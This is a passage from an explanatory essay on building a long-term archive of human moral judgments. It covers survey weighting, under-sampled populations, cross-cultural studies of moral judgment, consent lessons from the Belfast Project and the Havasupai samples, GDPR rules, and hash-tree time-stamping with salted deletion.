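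Anyone building an archive now should therefore copy the pre-2022 text the archive needs, where the law allows, rather than rely on links to other collections. For newspapers, a sealed deposit might be easier to negotiate than open access. A publisher that fears scraping could give a national library its pre-2022 articles on condition that nobody outside the library reads them for 20 years. Researchers who want to train models on historical text would have to wait, but a researcher in 2045 could still read what columnists wrote about eating animals in 2021.

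## Whose judgments are included

The builders of a new archive can decide whom to ask, while collectors of old text are limited to what writers left behind. The builders may want the archive to mirror a population, so that later readers can tell how common each view was. They may also want it to preserve the range of moral thought, including views that hardly anyone held. Both aims have to be funded from the same budget. A collector who can afford 1,000 interviews and spends 300 of them on small religious communities learns much more about those communities, but has fewer interviews left for measuring national opinion.

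### Mirroring a population

Even a random sample rarely matches the population, because some people are harder to reach or more likely to refuse. Survey researchers correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others. Suppose half of a country's people live in rural areas, but only 200 of the 1,000 people in a sample do. If 30% of the rural respondents and 60% of the urban ones say that farming animals for fur is acceptable, 60 rural and 480 urban people have said yes, or 54% of the sample. A researcher would give each rural respondent a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each urban respondent a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted figure is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%.

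The new figure is less biased but also less precise, because half of it now depends on 200 people. The effective sample size is roughly the size of an unweighted random sample that would be equally precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/1,562.5 = 640. The margin of error for an even split rises from about 3.1 to 3.9 percentage points.

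The loss can be much larger. In the Gallup World Poll, an international survey that began in 2005, weighting reduced 1,100 interviews conducted in South Korea in 2006 to the equivalent of about 300 (Gallup, *Country Data Set Details*, 2025).

Weighting works only if the rural people who answered resemble those who didn't. If interviewers visited only villages near main roads, giving those villagers more weight won't reveal what people in remote villages think. Researchers also need to know how common a characteristic is before they can weight by it. They can get the share of people who live in rural areas from a census, but not the share who think it wrong to kill insects.

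Weighting multiplies the answers of people who were interviewed, so it cannot correct for a group with nobody in the sample. In 2006, Gallup left out all the areas of Chile that the census defined as rural, which held about 15% of the population.

### Preserving the range of views

A random sample can miss a small group by chance, even when nobody has left it out. If a group makes up 0.1% of a population, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 people includes none of its members is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of including at most two is 92%, and two people are too few to show where the group's members disagree. A collector who wanted about 30 members would need a random sample of 30,000.

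If the group lives mainly in one region, the collector can hold extra interviews there and then weight the responses so that the region has its true share in the national figures. Gallup did this in the Philippines in 2006 for the autonomous region of Muslim Mindanao. Scattered groups require purposive collection, in which the collector seeks people out because of who they are or what they believe. The collector can find them through, for example, congregations, associations and introductions from other members.

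A purposive collection can't show how common a view is, so the archive should record how it found each person and keep purposively collected interviews out of its national percentages. Because large surveys already estimate national opinion on many moral questions, an archive with little money would probably add more by looking for the people those surveys miss.

### Who is missing from existing records

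Psychologists have drawn most of their evidence from a small part of humanity. Jeffrey Arnett (2008) found that 96% of the participants in six leading psychology journals came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. Many of the participants were students. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) criticised colleagues for generalising about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

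Research on moral judgment has the same weakness. Nearly all of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants lived in the UK, so it is unclear whether people elsewhere waver as much in their judgments. Online experiments open to anyone reach more countries, but the Moral Machine's visitors were disproportionately young, educated men.

A survey also excludes people who speak none of the languages it is conducted in. According to Global Findex's *Survey Methodology*, Gallup conducts the World Poll in more than 150 languages. That is many for a survey, but people speak roughly 7,000 languages. Gallup translates the questionnaire into the major languages of each country. In the poll's first round, interviewers used only Portuguese in Mozambique, only Nepali in Nepal and only Spanish in Guatemala, although many people in all three countries speak another language at home.

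Some people could take part in a second language, but this may change their answers. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. An archive should therefore record each person's first language and the language of the interview.

Carr-Hill (2013), in *Missing Millions and Measuring Development Progress*, notes that household surveys in developing countries typically omit homeless people, nomads and people in institutions by design, and in practice also underrepresent slums, dangerous areas and unstable households. He estimated that surveys miss 250 million people worldwide. *'Missing millions' could impair SDG monitoring efforts* (2015) reports a later estimate of 350 million from the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank. The missing people are only a few per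 cent of humanity, but they have unusual knowledge of some moral questions. For instance, a survey about how harshly the state should punish criminals will normally leave out current prisoners, who know what the punishment is like.

Prisoners are at least easy to find. *Finding and Counting Difficult to Reach Population Groups in the UK* explains that officials can already count people in institutions, though they may know little about them beyond sex and age. National surveys have also often missed refugees and stateless people (those whom no country recognises as citizens), but are starting to include them. Kveder and Schmieding, who work on statistics about displaced people, report that the United Nations' revised handbook on household surveys has a chapter on these groups for the first time in six decades. In 2025, a national survey in Bangladesh included Rohingya refugees for the first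 time, most of whom are stateless. These surveys cover living conditions rather than moral views, but an archive could use the same methods to find people.

Children are the largest missing group. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, but Gallup interviews people aged 15 and over, and the World Values Survey usually starts at 18. A ten-year-old would need simpler questions than an adult, but children's answers now are the only direct evidence of what they think in 2026.

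The World Values Survey's rules allow further gaps. WVS Indonesia explains that samples must cover at least 95% of the population and that teams may leave out regions with less than 1% to 3% of it. A sample could therefore omit fifty groups that each make up 0.1% of the country.

### What fieldwork adds

Anthropologists have reached some of the people pollsters and psychologists overlook. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, asked 322 people in ten societies to judge the same short stories. Eight were small and traditional societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

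Each participant heard four stories about theft, hitting someone, poisoning a well or breaking a food taboo. In some, the person acted deliberately or had a motive, while in others the act was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it. For example, a man might take somebody's bag on purpose or mistake it for his own. Participants then rated how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment, and what others would think of him.

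Across all ten societies, evidence of intent raised the odds of a judgment one step harsher about fivefold. The effect was largest for theft, where the odds rose twentyfold, and smallest for food taboos, where it wasn't statistically significant. Among the societies, it was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it wasn't significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. With only about 32 people per society, this doesn't prove that intent made no difference in those two.

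People in nearly every society, including Yasawa, were much more lenient towards a man who hit someone if he was defending himself or if the other man was blocking his way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. In Los Angeles, insanity and honest mistakes also counted as strong excuses, but on Yasawa they made no difference. No society accepted the excuse that the man sincerely believed hitting a weak person would toughen that person up.

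The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the answers were comparable. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, he noted that Yasawans had rated all four acts about equally mildly, and suggested they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story was also set among strangers, whereas Yasawan villagers nearly all know each other. Barrett replied that different interpretations of the stories might explain some or even all of the variation, but that systematic data were worth having even before anyone could explain them.

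Sperber is right that the study needed more local detail, but Yasawans changed their ratings for self-defence, so they weren't simply pointing to the middle every time. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) also describes a separate study in which Yasawans judged accidental harm more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did.

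Barrett and Saxe reject the conclusion that some societies generally care less about intent. In the data from the ten societies, the effect of intent varied about as much between types of wrongdoing as between societies. Someone who collected judgments about food taboos in one place and theft in another could mistake a difference between the questions for one between the cultures. An archive should therefore cover several kinds of wrongdoing in each society.

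The setting of a story can also affect how people judge it. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people tended to condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. If collectors replace a distant city with a local village to make a story easier to follow, they may change the answers.

### The Human Relations Area Files

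Fieldwork is slow, but anthropologists have been doing it for a long time, and the Human Relations Area Files, which began at Yale University in 1949, already bring much of it together. The archive contains thousands of ethnographies (detailed accounts of how a people lives) from hundreds of societies. Professional anthropologists index the texts paragraph by paragraph under subjects such as "Ethics" and "Norms", so a researcher can find passages about morality even in a book mainly about farming.

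Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used this archive to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting property. The researchers used the archive's sample of 60 societies across six world regions. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of reliable material about it and was studied for more than a year by at least one trained ethnographer who lived there and knew the language.

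They found 3,460 relevant paragraphs in 603 sources and recorded whether each presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of 962 such observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open stealing because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs, however, showed that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

That is good evidence that few societies condemn these behaviours outright, but weaker evidence that all societies approve of them. The coding rules let a paragraph count as approval if it merely mentioned a phrase like "family loyalty", which already sounds like praise. Fairness appeared in only nine of the 60 societies, and the coders initially disagreed about it so often that Cohen's kappa was 0.14. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to show more of the seven values, so some of the gaps probably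 reflect what ethnographers happened to write down.

The bigger problem for historians of moral opinion is that the results don't describe individuals or particular years. The sources appeared between 1704 and 2009, and Curry and colleagues could not measure how much people within a society disagreed. One sentence describes the Bemba's deep respect for their elders' authority, but we can't tell from it how many Bemba the writer had asked, or whether any of them were young. The archive's strength is that it keeps the original texts, so other researchers can use them to study different questions.

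### Outsiders' reports and translation

An outsider may notice things that members of a society take for granted, but can also generalise too quickly. Many people in Madagascar believe that incest brings disaster, such as failed crops, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that these people understand the importance of intent very well, even in cases of incest. If somebody breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, an apology and a replacement are enough, but deliberate damage leads to a village assembly and a heavier penalty. A visitor who heard only about the incest belief could wrongly report that people there don't care about intent.

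An outsider's findings also depend on whom they talk to. Bronisław Malinowski did the fieldwork for his studies of exchange in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, during the First World War. When Annette Weiner worked there in the 1970s, she found that he had largely overlooked the wealth that women made and distributed after a death. An archive can reduce the risk of such omissions by training local interviewers and by recording who they are, since people may hide views from a neighbour that they would tell a stranger.

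Translators can introduce errors that nobody notices later. The World Values Survey starts from an English questionnaire, and according to IHSN, teams often check their translation by having a second person translate it back into English. This catches obvious mistakes, but a good translator may guess what an awkward phrase was meant to say and restore the original English wording, which hides the error.

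Sometimes a survey's answer options don't match the moral categories a respondent uses. Islamic jurists traditionally sort acts into five groups: obligatory, recommended, neutral, disliked and forbidden. A Muslim who considers smoking disliked but not forbidden has no exact answer to a question that offers only "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong". The measurement invariance tests that survey researchers use may not detect this mismatch, but a later translator can correct it if the archive keeps the respondent's own words in her own language.

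### Who speaks for a tradition

A minority tradition is a body of moral thought held by a group too small or marginal to show up in ordinary samples. A collector who wants to record one might begin with its leaders, who usually know its texts and arguments well. But leaders may present one side of an internal dispute as the whole group's view.

India's 2011 census counted about 57,000 Parsis, whose Zoroastrian ancestors came from Persia. A random sample of 1,000 Indians would include no Parsis about 95% of the time. Some Parsi trusts hold that a woman who marries outside the community loses the right to enter its fire temples. Goolrokh Gupta, a Parsi who married a Hindu, spent years fighting one of these trusts in court. A collector who interviewed only the trustees would record a view that some Parsis hold but miss the view of Parsis like Gupta.

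A tradition's most respected texts can disagree. In a comment on the cooperation study, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. An entry that read "Confucians put family first" would leave out Xunzi's view.

Another commenter, the psychologist Paul Bloom, asked about utilitarians who give relatives no special moral weight and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues replied that such people are "outliers" who don't represent humanity as a whole. That answer is fair if the question is what most societies approve of, but it is a bad reason to leave dissenters out of an archive. In 1738, Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned Benjamin Lay, who had published a book attacking members for keeping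 slaves. In 1776, Philadelphia's Quakers barred their members from owning slaves. Most dissenters never win over their community, but a collector can't tell in advance which ones will.

A practical approach is to interview officials, ordinary members, known critics and people who have left. The collector should ask each person what they think and, separately, what their tradition teaches. A monk can then describe a rule accurately and add that he considers it mistaken. Communities may want a say in who gives these interviews and who can read them. The next section covers this along with consent.

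### How much each judgment should count

Researchers who want a single figure from the archive have to decide how to combine people's judgments. Suppose a country has a million people who belong to three traditions:

| Tradition | Members | Share who approve of a practice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 20% |
| B | 99,000 | 60% |
| C | 1,000 | 90% |

If every person counts equally, 24% of the country approves. If every tradition counts equally, the figure is 57%, the average of the three shares.

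People who favour counting persons equally can argue that nobody's conscience should matter more because they belong to a small group. If traditions are weighted equally, one member of C counts as much as 900 members of A. People who favour equal weights for traditions can reply that size is a poor guide to moral insight. A tradition may be small because its neighbours conquered it or suppressed its language, and counting persons equally would let that history affect the archive's figures.

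Giving traditions equal weight requires deciding what counts as a tradition, so whoever draws up the list can influence the result. If A splits into two churches over a question of ritual, there are now four traditions and the average falls from 57% to about 48%, even though both churches keep A's views on the practice.

A third proposal gives more weight to better-reasoned judgments. It has some appeal for an archive of considered judgments, because Rawls also wanted to rely on competent judges. But someone has to define good reasoning, which psychologists have found difficult. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in stages, with appeals to abstract principles at the top. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* explains that people from collectivist cultures more often gave conventional reasons, which put them lower on his scale. Critics answered that the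 scale was biased towards Western ideas and that other moral systems are equally sophisticated but rest on different principles.

It would be safer to weight judgments by how people reached them, for example by whether they knew the relevant facts and had considered an objection. Even this favours people with the time and education for a long interview.

The right way to weight the judgments depends on how they will be used. To find out whether a country's values have drifted, a researcher should count people equally, because the question is about the population. Someone looking for arguments needs no weights, since an objection from one nomadic herder is as useful as the same objection from a thousand city dwellers. But anyone who trains an AI system on the archive has to choose weights, because using the records as they are gives more weight to the groups the collectors interviewed most.

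### Keeping individual records

The archive's builders don't have to settle this dispute if they keep each person's answers separately. Nobody could work out from the 57% average alone that 24% of the population approved. A later researcher could calculate either figure, or use a method that nobody has yet proposed, from the individual answers, the traditions people said they belonged to, and each person's chance of being sampled.

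Barrett and colleagues put the raw data from their study of ten societies online, so a later re-analysis could test a question that the original article had not. Barrett and Saxe report that the re-analysis found people excused mistakes and accidents less in societies with tighter kinship ties. Averages for each society would have been enough for this comparison only if they had separated mistakes from other excuses.

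Separate records let a later researcher give a nomad's answer more weight, but they can't supply an answer that nobody collected. If the collectors treated A as a single tradition and interviewed only its main church, researchers can't calculate what its smaller branches thought. The archive should therefore also list whom its collectors approached, who refused, and which groups they left out and why. Gallup does some of this for the World Poll. According to its entry for Saudi Arabia in 2005, interviewers spoke only to Saudis and Arab expatriates, which excluded nearly half of the adult population. Without that note, a historian could easily mistake the results for the views of everyone living there, including migrant workers from South Asia.

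## Consent, withdrawal and proof of date

People who answer a collector's questions have to agree to how their answers will be used, but nobody in 2026 can say how researchers will want to use them in 2045. New uses can appear quickly. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, using a script from the American Voices Project, and had a language model simulate each person from the transcript. On questions from the General Social Survey, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Park's participants had agreed to this, but people who told the American Voices Project their life stories in 2019 could hardly have imagined such a use.

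### What people can agree to in advance

Specific consent covers a single study described to participants. Under broad consent, participants agree to a range of future research, usually on condition that a committee approves each project. Under dynamic consent, the archive stays in touch with participants, typically through a website, and asks them about each new use.

| Type of consent | Training an AI system on the record | Simulating the person |
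|---|---|---|
| Specific | Only if the original form described it | Only if the original form described it |
| Broad | Probably, if the form mentioned AI research and the committee approves | Doubtful, unless the form mentioned it |
| Dynamic | If the person says yes when asked | If the person says yes when asked |

Specific consent gives participants the most protection, but the form they sign in 2026 will not describe most of the uses that matter in 2045. Dynamic consent works only while the archive can reach people, and a participant who is 60 now will be 79 by then. If the archive treats silence as refusal, it will gradually lose everyone who has died or changed their email address, and if it treats silence as agreement, it is relying on broad consent. Some broad consent is therefore hard to avoid, even though participants can't weigh risks that were not described to them.

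An archive can at least ask separate questions about the uses we can already foresee, such as training a model and simulating a participant. A model trained on thousands of records mostly blends them, although it may memorise some passages. A simulation produces new statements in one identifiable person's name, and others may take them for her own. It would be sensible to rule out simulation unless the person has expressly agreed to it. Participants could also name someone to decide for them after their death. The consent form should state that withdrawal cannot undo a published quotation or remove a record's influence from a model already trained on it.

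### The Belfast Project

Collectors can also promise more than they can deliver. In 2001, Boston College began recording interviews with people who had fought in the Troubles, the conflict in Northern Ireland that started in the late 1960s. The project covered 26 republicans, 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one member of law enforcement, according to *In re* (2012), a ruling by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Secrecy mattered a great deal to the republicans. *Archives Beyond the Pale* (George, 2013) quotes the college's later explanation that the Irish Republican Army (IRA) could punish members with death for breaking its code of silence.

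Before the project started, the college's librarian warned the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, that the college might not be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract required a guarantee to interviewees "to the extent American law allows", but the agreement interviewees signed left those words out. It restricted access until the interviewee's death and stated that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

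In 2010, Moloney published a book based on interviews with two participants who had died, including Brendan Hughes, a former IRA member. News reports revealed that another former member, Dolours Price, had given an interview and admitted a part in several killings. One victim was Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten who disappeared from Belfast in 1972. British police were investigating her death, and in 2011 US prosecutors used a treaty with the UK to subpoena the Hughes and Price interviews. The prosecutors later demanded everything in the republican interviews that concerned McConville.

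The college handed over Hughes's recordings because his death had ended the restriction, but it contested the other demands. Moloney and one of the interviewers brought their own case and lost. The appeals court held that breaking a promise of confidentiality is not by itself a legally recognised injury. In response to the second subpoena, the trial judge ordered the college to release 85 interviews. On appeal, the First Circuit's *In re* (2013) found that several of them had nothing to do with McConville, and RCFP, an American press-freedom organisation, reports that the college finally had to release 11.

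The recordings were of little use to prosecutors in the one trial that rested largely on them. Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell, a man in his eighties, with encouraging McConville's murder. In 2019 the judge ruled that Bell's taped confession had been "improperly and dishonestly induced", according to The Irish Times' *Boston tapes project is sharply criticised by judge in Ivor Bell case*. He excluded the tapes and told the jury to acquit, as The Irish Times' *Ivor Bell found not guilty of soliciting murder of Jean McConville* reports. By then the college had offered to return recordings to interviewees who wanted them back, so historians may also have lost some of the material.

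George asks archivists to decide whether they want a legal privilege like the one that protects conversations between lawyers and clients. Such a privilege would make people more willing to speak, but it could have kept McConville's children from learning who killed their mother. US courts are reluctant to create new privileges, so an archive shouldn't count on one.

People's reasons for their moral judgments often include personal history. A woman explaining her view of abortion may mention having had one, and a later law could make that admission risky. American researchers can sometimes get a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which protects identifiable research data against US subpoenas, though a project on moral opinion might not qualify. A safer course is to avoid asking about crimes and to destroy the list that connects names to records. Participants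 could keep a random code so that they could still find and withdraw their answers. Destroying the list offers less protection for long interviews, because a voice or a life story can identify someone without a name.

### The Havasupai samples

The Havasupai, a people of about 650 who live in the Grand Canyon, had a high rate of diabetes. From 1990, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the research was about diabetes. The written consent form was much broader and referred to the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research supported the view that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, whereas the tribe's tradition places its origin in the canyon.

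Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe and some of its members sued. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. The geneticist who led the work maintained that she had permission for wider studies. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the consent was valid.

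An archive that relied on broad consent could repeat this mistake without breaking any written promise. Someone might agree to "research on moral attitudes" after an interviewer has talked only about animals, then later learn that a company used her answers to predict how members of her church vote. A collector can reduce this risk by asking participants to explain in their own words what they agreed to, and by keeping a recording of the whole explanation they received.

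Removing names would not have prevented the harm the Havasupai complained of, because the research's claim about migration covered the whole tribe, including people who had given no blood.

### The CARE principles

Indigenous researchers and their allies published the CARE principles in 2019 to deal with harms of this kind. They wrote them as a complement to the FAIR principles, which ask scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. CARE has four parts:

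- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous communities should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should have a say in how others collect, use and share it.
- **Responsibility:** people who work with the data should show how their work supports the community, and help it build the skills to use the data itself.
- **Ethics:** the community's own values should guide judgments of benefit and harm, including harm to later generations.

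An archive might negotiate an agreement with a tribal council before interviewing anyone, let the council object to new uses, and give the community a copy of the material in its own language.

The second principle can conflict with the individual's right to speak. A council that controls access could block interviews with the community's dissenters. One possible compromise is to let the community decide on shared material, such as sacred stories or claims about what the tradition teaches, and let each person decide on their own opinions. The two sometimes overlap, since someone may reject a ritual for reasons that reveal how her community performs it.

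### Consent for scraped text

People whose words a crawler collects usually haven't agreed to anything. The next best evidence is what website owners permit, which *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited across 14,000 web domains that feed three large AI training datasets. The團隊 used Wayback Machine copies to trace changes in each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024.

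In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these datasets came from sites whose robots.txt file fully blocked at least one crawler run by the AI companies or web archives in the study. By April 2024, that share was 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the dataset. Terms of service restricted crawling for a larger share of the text, reaching 45% in Google's C4, one of the three datasets.

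Some crawlers were still allowed to collect text that these figures count as restricted. Among the largest sources in C4, sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers for 25.9% of the text but the Internet Archive's for only 3.2%. Longpre and colleagues also found that a site's robots.txt file and its terms often contradicted each other. The file is a poor way to express consent because it can name a crawler but can't distinguish between uses, such as saving a page for historians and training a chatbot on it.

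Restrictions have continued to grow, and hundreds of news sites block the Internet Archive. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same month, commits its signatories to obeying robots.txt. EU copyright law, however, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works they can lawfully access for text mining in scientific research, even if the owner objects. In the US, a judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated ones. An archive also keeps its copies, so it needs to obtain them lawfully.

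None of these rules shows what the writer wanted. Reddit can permit or forbid copying of a post in which someone asks strangers whether she wronged her sister, but Reddit's permission doesn't show that she agreed. If she later deletes the post, an archive has good reason to treat that as a withdrawal, even if her reason was as minor as a spelling mistake. The archive could then remove the text or seal it for several decades. The case for keeping a deleted newspaper column or a politician's speech is stronger, because its author addressed the public and other people may have acted on it.

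### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. Much of an archive of moral judgments probably falls under this rule. In 2020 a British employment tribunal accepted ethical veganism as a philosophical belief under discrimination law, and a data-protection authority could well take the same view. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that the protection also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. Answers on divorce and contraception might therefore be protected because they suggest that the person is Catholic.

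An archive may process such data if the person gives explicit consent or has clearly made the information public. The GDPR also permits processing for archiving in the public interest and for scientific and historical research, if EU or national law provides for it and the archive takes precautions such as replacing names with codes. The archive can then keep data longer and reuse data others collected for another purpose. The regulation's preamble describes public-interest archives as bodies with a legal duty to preserve records, such as national archives, so a private foundation would probably have to rely on consent or the research provisions.

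People can generally demand erasure if they withdraw their consent and the archive has no other legal ground for keeping the data. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, and for archiving and research where erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one record out of ten thousand will rarely do so. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidance on blockchains in April 2025 and the final version in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) explain that when storage rests on consent, the data must be deleted or anonymized if that consent is withdrawn.

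The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, though countries can add their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions about their data. Almost everyone who gives an interview in 2026 will be dead by 2100 and have no rights under the GDPR. The archive's own promises will then matter more than the law, except where a record also describes a living person.

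### How a time stamp works

Even if an archive respects people's wishes, a historian may suspect that someone altered the records or invented them later. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the American research company Bellcore, worked out how to date a digital file without relying on paper or ink. They saw problems with the obvious solution of depositing a copy with a trusted company, which could read the file, lose it, or help a client lie about the date.

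Their solution starts with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The client can therefore send only the hash and keep the text private. The service adds the date and time, signs the result digitally and returns it as a certificate.

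The service could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link every certificate to the one before it:

certificate = (number, time, client, hash of the file, link)

link = (previous time, previous client, previous file's hash, hash of the previous link)

If the service wanted to claim in October that it had received a file in March, the certificates it issued just after that date would have to contain the file's hash, but other clients already hold those certificates. It also can't prepare a certificate for next March, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before. To fake a date, it would have to invent a chain of certificates longer than the most suspicious checker would follow.

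Another proposed method needs no central service. The file's hash selects a group of other users, who all sign and date it. If half of all users were willing to cheat and each hash selected 50 users, a forger would need to try about 2⁵⁰ hashes, or a million billion, to find one that selected only cheats. An archive could adapt this by asking randomly selected libraries to sign.

Publishing a hash widely provides a simpler check. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used the linking idea since 1995 and was still publishing its hash in the New York Times in 2018. To change the date, a forger would have to replace every library's copy of the newspaper.

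### A tree of four records

An archive can't print a separate hash for each of a million records. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes a solution called a hash tree, which combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

Suppose an archive has four records, A, B, C and D, with the hashes 17, 42, 63 and 9. Real hashes are much longer, and the rule for combining them is far harder to reverse. Here the rule is to multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits.

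| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A and B | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| Combine C and D | 3 × 63 + 7 × 9 = 252 | 52 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 45 + 7 × 52 = 499 | 99 (root) |

The archive prints 99 in a newspaper. To prove the date of record C later, its owner needs the record itself, D's hash (9), the combined hash of A and B (45), and a note of which side each number goes on. A checker hashes C to get 63, combines it with 9 to get 52, then combines 45 with 52 to get 99, the number in the newspaper. The checker never sees the other three records. If someone had altered C so that its hash became 64, the final result would be 20, which doesn't match the newspaper.

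The proof grows slowly because each extra level adds one hash but doubles the number of records. It needs two extra hashes for four records and only 20 for about a million.

Archives can use existing time-stamp services instead of building their own. Commercial services will sign a root for a small fee, and EU law presumes that the date on a "qualified" time stamp is accurate unless someone proves otherwise. OpenTimestamps, a free service, records roots on the Bitcoin blockchain, a public chain of linked hashes with copies on thousands of computers. Using two or three unrelated methods protects the archive if a company closes or somebody steals its signing key.

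### Renewing old stamps

Hash functions also become less secure over time. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta cited the hash function MD4 as seemingly "reasonably secure", but within five years the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin had found two different inputs with the same MD4 hash. People building an archive to last for decades must expect the same to happen to its hash function.

The archive can renew a stamp by applying a newer method before the old one fails. The 1991 paper suggested stamping only the old certificate again. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later, and the archive must stamp the file and its certificate together. The certificate contains only the file's old hash, so once forgers can make another file with the same hash, a renewed stamp on the certificate alone would also fit the forgery. Someone therefore has to keep the files, watch for weaknesses and renew the stamps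 in time, or the archive won't remain verifiable forever.

### What a stamp can't show

A cryptographic time stamp is evidence that a file existed by a stated time, but not that a human wrote it or meant what it says. A dishonest collector could use a language model to generate 10,000 interviews tonight and get genuine time stamps for them tomorrow. To rule that out, a later reader needs evidence of where the file came from, such as recordings, interviewers' notes, payment records, and reports from outsiders who watched some of the interviews.

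A stamp also cannot prove that a document existed before it was stamped. If someone finds an essay labelled 2019 and stamps it in 2026, the stamp proves only that the essay existed in 2026. Proving the earlier date requires older evidence, such as a copy that the Wayback Machine saved in 2019 or a printed edition in a library. A stamp made now can still help by proving what that older evidence looked like in 2026, which guards against later tampering.

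Selective disclosure is another way to cheat. A collector could stamp five versions of a survey and later reveal only the one whose results looked best in hindsight. Publishing the number of records alongside each root, with a description of the study, makes this harder. Stamping works best before anyone knows what they would want to change. As Haber and Stornetta observed, a company that routinely stamps all its documents will find it too late to tamper with them once it learns which are incriminating. The same is true of an archive, since nobody in 2026 knows which of today's opinions will embarrass people in 2045.

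### Deleting a record without breaking the rest

The hash tree lets participants exercise their right to withdraw without invalidating anyone else's proof, even though the system is designed to reveal every change. If the participant who wrote record C withdraws, the archive deletes C and keeps only its hash, 63. D's owner can still combine 63 with 9, then 45 with 52, to reach the published root, and the proofs for A and B don't change.

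The hash that remains after a record is deleted can reveal a short answer. Suppose a record contains only one of four verdicts on euthanasia, a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and a date in 2026. There are 4 × 101 × 365 = 147,460 possible records. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in about a second, so anyone who knew which hash was a participant's could find the matching record and recover her deleted answer.

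A salt, a long random string that the archive adds to a record before hashing it, prevents this guessing attack. With a salt of 128 random bits, an attacker would have to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible answer. Every record needs its own salt, and the archive must keep it secret. When a participant withdraws, the archive destroys the record and its salt. If a copy of the salt survives in an old backup, the attack works again.

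The EDPB cautiously accepts much of this reasoning. A salted hash still counts as personal data, and an unsalted one generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain. Once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided the salt was well chosen and never leaked and nobody has broken the hash function. The guidance also allows an anonymised entry to stay on a chain so that others can verify the remaining entries. But it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain, because the data is so hard to erase there, and recommends other tools for projects that don't need a blockchain's strong guarantees.

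An archive can follow this advice by publishing only the root and keeping the individual hashes in its own system. A root that combines thousands of salted hashes probably can't identify anyone, although no regulator or court appears to have ruled on this.

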